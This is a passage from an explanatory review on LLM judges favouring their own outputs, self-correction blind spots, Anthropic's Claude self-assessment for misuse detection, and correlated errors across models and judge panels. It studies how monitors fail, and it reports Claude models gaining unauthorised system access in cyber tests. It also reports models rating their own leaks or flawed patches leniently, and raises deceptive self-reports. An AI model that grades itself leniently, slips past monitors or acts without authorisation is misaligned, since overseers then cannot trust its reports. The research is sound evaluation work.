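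### Rubrics that a program can check

Many newer benchmarks replace the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that the judge checks one at a time. This might leave less room for favouritism. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 models on criteria that a program could also check. In IFEval, these are instructions such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion is a test that the code must pass, and the judge predicts the result by reading the code.

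One measure of self-preference takes the criteria that an output fails and finds the share that the judge wrongly marks as met. It then divides the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for outputs from models outside its family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and general leniency cancels out because it raises both rates.

| Judge | Own failures passed (code) | Unrelated models' failures passed (code) | Ratio (code) | Ratio (health advice) |
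|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. It was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and it passed its own failing code about half as often as Llama 4 Maverick did. GPT-5 is therefore the better judge of whether a single program works, but a poor choice for comparing GPT-5 with its competitors, since nearly all its leniency is towards its own code. It also passed the other GPT model's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models.

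On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on seven mistakes about its own outputs.

The last column of the table comes from HealthBench, which assesses medical conversations against human-written criteria that no program can check. The reference is a majority vote of five judges, one from each family, so it always includes a judge from the tested model's own family. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's own family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. Llama's ratios stayed well below 1, so its tendency to mark itself down does not depend on whether its family is included in the vote. Compared with its treatment of other models, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11.

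### Wrong answers that the judge can't recognise

A judge that picks winners at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If those answers should win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points, the difference between the two rates. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, scored 41.7 against the far stronger Llama-3.1-70B, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. The smallest model's high score could therefore reflect strong bias or an inability to tell good answers from bad.

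Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most reported self-preference has this second explanation. Studies of harmful self-preference look only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse. Those questions were hard for the judge, so it may also be unsure which answer is right when it grades them. If it picks its own answer half the time, it could be guessing.

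Their baseline keeps the judge, the question and the better answer but swaps out the judge's own answer for another model's answer that also lost to the better one. The difference

Δ = (probability of picking its own losing answer) − (probability of picking another model's losing answer)

is the part that depends on who wrote the text. The researchers computed it for repeats of four earlier studies, including both by Chen and colleagues. The table gives a selection.

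| Judge | Task | Probability of picking its own losing answer | Difference from other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-ended requests | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
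| Llama-3.2-3B | General knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

The smallest Qwen model was guessing. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance, but the results varied widely. Large models often still exceeded the baseline by around 20 points, particularly on general knowledge, where 7 of the 11 judges still had a significant preference for their own wrong answers. The result for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics is less certain because it comes from only 20 questions.

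The part of the measured favouritism that the baseline removes is still a problem, because a judge that picks a wrong answer half the time is a bad judge, whoever wrote the answer. It needs a different remedy, though, since hiding or disguising the author won't help when the judge is guessing, while using a more capable judge might.

The matching is also looser on open-ended tasks, where two answers count as equally bad if both lost to the same rival, even if one lost narrowly and the other badly. Two stricter versions of the test gave consistent but noisier results. One used only answers with the same wrong content, and the other used only models of similar ability.

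GPT-5's leniency towards its own code persisted in a similar test. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one competitor at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's and 12 times as often as Qwen3-235B's. Each comparison used only 209 to 247 tests, but the lowest bound of the three confidence intervals was a ratio of about 3.

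The objection applies only partly to the column comparison by Awuni and colleagues. The method compares judges on the same answers, so uncertainty cancels out when a request leaves all four judges equally unsure, but differences in uncertainty between judges remain. A judge that guesses gives every family about 0.5. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 while the others gave it 0.421, so these averages don't show whether the Yi judge favours Yi or is guessing.

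Qwen's lift could also come from guessing. Its answers were the strongest, so if the other judges guessed more often than the Qwen judge did, their scores for Qwen would be closer to 0.5 even without any favouritism. Gemma's lift is the hardest to explain by guessing, because the Gemma judge scored Gemma's answers above half, at 0.543, while the other judges scored them below half.

### Recognition, familiarity and similar reasoning

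An early explanation was that judges recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could identify their own summaries of news articles, and that models better at this favoured their own summaries more strongly. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that study with their baseline, the result reversed, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick its own losing summaries than those of other models.

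The reversal is also circular, because GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4, judged which summaries lost. If GPT-5 favours GPT-4's writing, the GPT-4 summaries that still lost were probably worse than the other models' losing summaries, and GPT-4 would have been right to reject them.

Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models, acting as judges, whether they had written a given output. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, and on IFEval the difference was too small to be clear. This fits the idea that recognition causes self-preference, but a judge might also be more likely to recognise its most typical outputs and prefer those for other reasons.

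Familiarity might explain why a judge would favour text it didn't write, which recognition of its own writing doesn't explain. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability that each judge assigned to every token in the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25.

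They then added this familiarity to their regression. Sharing a family with the judge had raised an answer's odds of support by about 35%, and this fell to 12% once familiarity was included. The regression coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but was still statistically significant.

The 61% does not measure how much of the family preference is caused by familiarity. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficients for technical reasons, and shared training data could make a relative's text both more predictable and more appealing without the first causing the second. Awuni and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

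Familiarity also explains less of the rubric results. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was still 1.48 on code but 0.94 on IFEval. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

A third explanation is that the judge reasons like the model it is grading. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when it writes the code, it may misread the problem in the same way when it grades the code, and so accept a faulty program as correct. This could happen even if the judge neither recognises the text nor prefers its style. It would fit GPT-5's leniency towards its relative's code and the finding by Goel and colleagues that judges favour models with similar errors. It would also explain why the effect is so much larger for code, where the judge has to follow an argument, than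 for rules like "no commas".

But shared conclusions can't explain all of the favouritism. When Roytburg and colleagues compared a judge's wrong answer only with other models' answers with the same wrong content, the results were much the same. The favouritism that remains in those cases must come from something else in the text, such as its wording or the steps leading to the answer.

### What reduces the bias

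If familiar style is part of the cause, disguising it should reduce the preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. In the comparison between the two Llama-3.1 base models, the smaller one's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and the larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4. In the comparison between two Qwen models, the smaller one's score fell only from 8.4 to 5.9. Some of the preference therefore seems to depend on content that rewriting preserves, or on the judge's lack of skill.

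The same researchers also fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on identical conversations. Their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that their developers had fine-tuned separately. Training on the same data makes the models more alike, so each is less likely to prefer its own answers, but it doesn't make either a better judge and may give them more errors in common. It could also create a different bias, called preference leakage, if one of the judges had written the training data.

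Changing the judging format reduces self-preference somewhat. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much less of it with rubrics than with pairwise comparisons. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. Adding judges from other families had a larger effect in the most extreme case, where a five-judge vote cut GPT-5's ratio on code from 20.2 to 4.2.

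The evidence on whether reasoning reduces judges' preference for their own answers is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and less often still if they had been trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their baseline and found no consistent benefit. In mathematics, reasoning lowered the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would pick its own wrong answer from 32.9% to 16.2%, but raised it from 35.7% to 45.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B's preference for its own wrong answers over those of other models also rose, from −2.8 to +18.4 points.

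Reasoning can make a judge both more accurate and more partial to its own outputs. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave correct verdicts 84% of the time at its default setting and 92% at its highest reasoning effort, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. This can happen when extra reasoning corrects more of the judge's mistakes about other models' outputs than about its own.

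## Models that check their own work

Many systems have no separate judge. A coding assistant writes a patch and then reviews it in the same conversation, or a model drafts a proof and then looks for gaps in it. The review depends on whether the model can detect a mistake it has just made, since it isn't choosing between its own answer and a rival's.

### Answer, critique, revise

In the usual loop, a model answers a question, writes a critique of its answer and uses the critique to revise the answer. It may repeat the last two steps several times. If the model gets no new information from outside, any improvement has to come from knowledge it already had but failed to use the first time.

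Self-checking works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Factoring a large number, for example, is much harder than multiplying two proposed factors to check them. Self-checking can also fix slips, since a model that drops a minus sign once will probably keep it on a second attempt. The check is better still if the model can run its code or look something up, because the result then comes from a tool rather than the model's memory.

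A model can't fix a false belief by checking its own work. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" and then approve that answer, because it uses the same weights to write and to check. Its errors in writing and checking are then perfectly correlated, so the approval is no evidence that the answer is correct.

Revision can also spoil right answers. Let a be the model's accuracy before the critique, f the share of wrong answers that it fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

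new accuracy = a + (1 − a) × f − a × s.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and that 120 of its errors come from false beliefs and 80 from slips. Critiquing its own answers fixes half of the slips, a gain of 40 right answers, but none of the false beliefs. If the critique also leads the model to replace 5% of its right answers with wrong ones, it loses 40 right answers and accuracy stays at 80%. For accuracy to rise from that level, the share of wrong answers fixed has to be more than four times the share of right answers spoiled. At 95% accuracy, it has to be more than nineteen times as large, so a more accurate model needs a critic that raises fewer false alarms.

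Early results were mixed. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, including their own, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A person still decided whether each criticism was right. Models did worse when they had to correct their own reasoning without help. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites 2023 work by Huang and colleagues, which found that models give worse feedback on their own answers when they have no labels showing which are wrong. Later studies attributed the problem to difficulty noticing and locating errors. Training doesn't always fix it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a trained self-checker called ReVISE, whose output got worse with further refinement under some conditions.

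### The same mistake in someone else's words

A model that doesn't correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to do so, or may fail to use knowledge it has. Tsui separated these explanations by giving 14 open non-reasoning models the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui put the wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply for the model to continue.

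The measure compares how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. The errors ranged from slips in simple sums to real mistakes that language models had made on harder problems. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses, but it only had to compare each final answer with a known correct answer.

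Tsui traces the effect to training data. In five common datasets for fine-tuning ordinary chat models, the median example contains no word like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, without any training, reduced it by 89.3% on average. But every test item contained a mistake, so these figures measure only the f in the formula above, not how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

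Models' activations also provide evidence. Tsui recorded them in a Llama and a Qwen model at the end of each mistake, then subtracted the average for users' mistakes from the average for the model's own. Steering the models along this difference made them correct mistakes in their own replies. But the model starts a new reply after a user's mistake and continues an existing one after its own, so the difference may reflect the position of the mistake as much as its apparent author. Tsui therefore makes claims only about the role a text has in the conversation.

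The blind spot is large partly because the models could recognise most of the inserted errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented those as coming from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of the remaining errors probably came from gaps in knowledge, which attributing the answer to someone else can't fill, though some may have had other causes.

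### Leniency towards one's own actions

Nobody had asked Tsui's models to check anything. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate how correct or how risky an action was, such as a code patch or the sending of an email. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other two formats, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in answer to a follow-up question. The action stayed the same across formats, so differences in its quality or style can't explain a difference in ratings.

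One experiment used patches for problems in real software, and the software's own tests showed which patches worked. The score is the probability that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one, so 0.5 is chance. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when asked in a follow-up question and 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same response as the patch. The score dropped mostly because GPT-5 rated failing patches higher.

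The format alone doesn't explain this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them itself, it still scored 0.99. Telling a model in a new conversation that it, or another model, had written a patch also had little effect, usually moving its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Models were most lenient when they had actually produced the action and it also appeared as their own earlier turn.

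Other tests produced larger changes. One used only patches in which misleading code comments had led the model to introduce a security flaw. Models were up to five times as likely to approve these patches when the patches appeared as the models' own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason made no consistent difference.

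These tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown. Developers often test a monitor on stored examples from other models or from people, where the leniency mostly disappears. A monitor can therefore pass that test and then do worse on the actions it was built to watch.

A developer can easily remove this leniency by copying the action into a new conversation and asking about it there, but any gaps in knowledge that led to the action will remain. GPT-5 evidently had the knowledge it needed to judge these patches, because it ranked its own work almost perfectly in a new conversation. Pombal and colleagues still found it lenient towards its own failing code, but they used a different task and measure. A judge can rank patches perfectly while giving each one two extra points, and it will then approve more of the bad ones.

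### Training a model to doubt its own proofs

Reasoning models write many more corrections than the models in Tsui's main test, but they are not necessarily good judges of their finished work. *FABSVer* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers become overconfident in their own outputs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the same problem with mathematical proofs, where a flawed argument can still reach the right final answer. When DeepSeek's model wrote and assessed a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier model did not.

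DeepSeek's solution was to reward the model for assessing its own proofs honestly. During training, the model writes a proof and then an analysis of it that ends in a score, s′. The verifier gives the proof a separate score, s, which is the reward for the proof. The model earns a further reward when s′ is close to s, and the verifier also checks whether the analysis is sound. The model therefore gets more reward for reporting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and the most for a correct proof that it scores as correct.

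The verifier removes the circularity during training because its score doesn't depend on the model's assessment of itself. But the verifier is another language model, so the training also rewards the model for missing any kind of error that the verifier misses.

Training a model to check its answers can also improve the answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models only to judge their own solutions. On six mathematics benchmarks, they did about as well as models trained to solve the problems, and sometimes better, with shorter reasoning. *FABSVer* trains models in both solving and checking, and reports gains in both. Mathematics is a favourable case because a model's verdicts on its own work can be checked against an answer key. Most tasks people give models, including judging whether a conversation is harmful, have no answer key.

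### Claude's reports on its own conversations

Anthropic has used self-checking on live conversations since June 2026 to find people who use Claude to cause harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

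Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with those of "a stronger prompted classifier". Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged, and 94% of those it marked high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. They don't name the model behind the classifier in their summary of these results. It is very likely another Claude model, since Anthropic says elsewhere that its misuse classifiers are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models.

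Claude's training also involved a related model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Mythos Preview read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for, among other things, giving priority scores close to those of Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also runs the comparison classifier, which is plausible but unconfirmed, the 78% largely measures how well Claude learned to copy Mythos Preview.

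### What 78% agreement can mean

When a stronger classifier is too expensive to run on every conversation, it is useful to know how closely a cheaper substitute agrees with it. That agreement doesn't show what share of the harmful conversations either one finds.

An invented example shows how far apart those can be. Suppose that 1,200 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier flags 1,000, of which 900 are harmful and 100 are false alarms, so it misses 300 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of those same 1,000 conversations and 990 (1%) of the other 99,000.

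| What self-assessment flags | Harmful conversations caught | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 of the classifier's false alarms and none of the 300 it missed | 680 | 57% |
| None of the false alarms and all 300 it missed | 1,080 | 90% |

Both rows have 78% agreement and a false-positive rate of 1%. In the second row, 300 of the supposed false positives are real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Two related models that share blind spots will be closer to the first row, and this can't be detected from the agreement figure.

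Harmless conversations are so common that flagging even 1% of them produces many flags. In this example, self-assessment flags 1,770 conversations, only 44% of which the classifier also flags. If the classifier flagged 100 conversations in 100,000 instead of 1,000, that share would fall to about 7%. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system groups the flags by organisation every day and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the company's safety team. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, although the model may misunderstand an unusual but legitimate business in the same way each time.

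To find the true detection rate, people would have to label a random sample of conversations without seeing either method's verdict. The sample would have to include many conversations that neither method flagged, since any cases both methods missed would be among them.

### The case for asking Claude

The simplest argument for the method is that it takes little extra computation. A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, while Claude has just processed it and still has the intermediate results in memory, so it only needs to read a short instruction and write a few tokens. According to 凤凰网, this adds less than 2% to the computation, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate classifiers.

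Another argument for having a model check its own work is that a small filter may miss the point of a long technical exchange that the model in the conversation understood well enough to answer. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as Claude does. In a test on four models of different sizes, the share of violations found at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. If a Claude model supplied the labels for that test, some of the rise could come from larger models agreeing more with the labeller, including on its mistakes.

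Another experiment is harder to explain as imitation. The researchers removed all examples of some kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks or financial fraud, from the training data. Claude still detected those kinds of harm almost as often, and its detection rate for fraud stayed at 80% or higher. It seems to have learned a general idea of what makes a request harmful, not just the categories its teacher marked. But a model can also learn such an idea from a relative, so this doesn't show that Claude and its teacher differ where the teacher is wrong.

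The best evidence for self-assessment comes from cases that other tools had missed. In one, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. Investigators can examine such cases directly, so the findings don't depend on Claude's opinion. The cases show that self-assessment adds to Anthropic's other tools, but they can't show how many violations none of the tools detect.

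### The case against

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a small separate filter understands less than the main model but is isolated from whatever led that model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the same weights process the same conversation, including the parts that misled the model the first time. This can succeed only if the request to reflect changes how Claude interprets the conversation.

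Experiments by Khullar and colleagues support this worry. Self-assessment asks Claude a follow-up question in the original conversation, and their models were lenient in that format. The researchers, two of the four from Anthropic, warn against choosing it for the savings from reusing a conversation already in memory. But their results don't transfer directly to Claude, because they asked models without special training to rate their own actions, whereas Claude has been trained for self-assessment and mainly rates the user's request.

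Leniency should still matter more when Claude went along with a harmful request than when it refused. If Claude refused, it has already treated the request as harmful, so flagging it afterwards is easy, whereas flagging a request it complied with means saying that its own reply was a mistake. A user may also have got real help when Claude complied. Each assessment records whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could report separate detection rates for refusals and compliance. A much lower rate after compliance would suggest leniency.

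Full context can bias a monitor, even one outside the conversation. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to noze's summary, *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could read the model's written reasoning and about 50% when it could not. More flags aren't necessarily more accurate, but the size of the difference suggests that the monitor accepted the model's justifications for actions it would otherwise have flagged. A model assessing itself may have the same problem, because it starts from a conversation that its own reasoning has already shaped.

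Self-assessment has also caught Claude taking actions that users had not authorised. These are harder for Claude to catch than misuse, because a harmful user has no control over how Claude was trained to report, but a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments. A clean report would then not distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one. 凤凰网 also notes that a model's deception could extend to its self-assessments.

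## Errors that different models share

A judge from another company isn't grading its own outputs, so it can't favour them or be lenient towards its own earlier actions. But it catches the subject's false beliefs only if it doesn't share them. In the approval calculation for two models, the value of an approval depended on how often both were wrong on the same question, which researchers can measure wherever questions have known answers.

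### Two measures of overlap

One measure takes the questions that both models got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong option.

The other is the similarity measure from Goel and colleagues, called CAPA, which covers all the questions and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Write a₁ and a₂ for the two models' accuracies and k for the number of options. Independent models give the same answer with probability

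expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1),

and the similarity is

(observed agreement − expected) / (1 − expected).

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities each model gives to every option instead of its final answer, so two models that are almost evenly split between A and B count as similar even if one chooses A and the other B.

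In this invented example, three models each get six of ten questions right. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Question | Correct | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | D | D | D | **A** |
| 5 | A | A | A | **C** |
| 6 | C | C | **B** | **D** |
| 7 | B | **D** | **D** | **D** |
| 8 | D | **A** | **A** | D |
| 9 | A | **B** | **C** | A |
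| 10 | C | **A** | C | C |

X and Y are both wrong on three questions and choose the same wrong option on two of them, a rate of 67%. They give the same answer to seven of the ten questions. The expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41, so their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41) / 0.59 = 0.49.

X and Z are both wrong only on question 7, where they choose the same option, so their rate is 100%. But they give the same answer to only four questions, and their similarity is −0.02. Z would be a more useful check on X than Y would, because Z's answers differ from X's on three of X's four errors, while Y's differ on two. The rate doesn't reflect this because it doesn't account for how rarely X and Z are both wrong.

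Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, take the share of questions that both models got wrong, out of those that at least one got wrong, and multiply it by the rate of matching wrong answers. That gives 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.40 for X and Y and 1/7 × 1 = 0.14 for X and Z.

### Accurate models make similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another, and had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions. On the first leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. On the second, where each question has four options, the figures were 60% and 33%.

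Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made matching errors more often, and so did more accurate models. On the four-option questions, sharing a company raised the rate of matching errors by about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 13 points. On the other leaderboard the two effects were closer, at about 7 points for sharing a company and 5 for accuracy.

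Developer names can also be a poor way to identify related models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their measure. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

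*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that models acting as traders behaved more alike as their general ability rose. It suggests two possible causes. Capable models trained on overlapping data may pick out the same features of a problem, or training on human preferences may push them towards the same kinds of response. The experiments don't distinguish between the two.

### What similarity does to a judge's scores

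Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models both resemble a good judge and deserve high scores. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Differences in writing ability could explain part of the remaining correlation, because only the scored answers were free text.

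When Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a shared wrong answer counted as correct. Judges underrated more accurate models because right answers that differed from the judge's wrong ones counted as errors.

### Whether another family is far enough away

Researchers have since repeated the comparison between families on newer models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

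| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Josef Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Josef Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Choosing a model from another family lowers the correlation between errors, but usually not by much. The models in each of the three most correlated pairs among Kohli's judges were from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

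A developer can therefore better judge whether two models make different errors by measuring the overlap than by going by the models' names. In the fact-checking study, replacing a judge's verdicts with a second system's helped most (10.0 points) where the two systems' errors were least similar, and least (3.0 points) where they were most similar. This comparison covers only six arrangements, so it is suggestive at best.

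Measuring how much models' errors overlap normally requires questions with known answers, but Tieman and Markou propose a method that doesn't. They collect 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compress pairs of answers with ordinary file-compression software. Two texts that share patterns compress to a smaller total size together than separately. Tieman and Markou adjust for text length and character frequencies, then compare the result with the models' errors on ten benchmarks. Pairs whose texts shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, even at equal ability. The average correlation between structural difference and shared errors was modest, at −0.22. Differences in the answers' meaning did not improve the prediction.

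### How many judges a panel is worth

If one judge shares the subject's errors, a panel of several might seem safer. The benefit depends on the same correlation. Suppose n judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

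The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective size:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. A hundred such judges are worth 1.98, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/r, which is 2.

On the first of three language tasks, the average correlation among Kohli's nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason first lowered the equivalent number to 1.9. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on the same three tasks and found them equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges.

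The effective size describes how errors scatter, not how accurate the panel is, so it is more practical to compare a panel's majority vote with its best member. The last row of the table comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
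|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The 15 models in the legal test averaged about 75% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on roughly 98% of the questions. Instead, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

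Some of these shared errors come from flaws in the test. Of the ten questions that models most often missed, two depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, and one had an option whose words and figures contradicted each other. Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered by ability rather than by company, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. However, they measured raw agreement, and accurate models agree more often because they are right more often.

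Unanimous agreement among models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first set, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been. The answer counted as correct was the majority choice of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.7 independent ones, which is better than on the whole set.

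Panels of different models also gain little when the answer is a number. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three together worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of models on rough estimates of unknown quantities, and none of the thousands of mixed teams did significantly better than the best team made up of copies of one model.

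### When a panel does help

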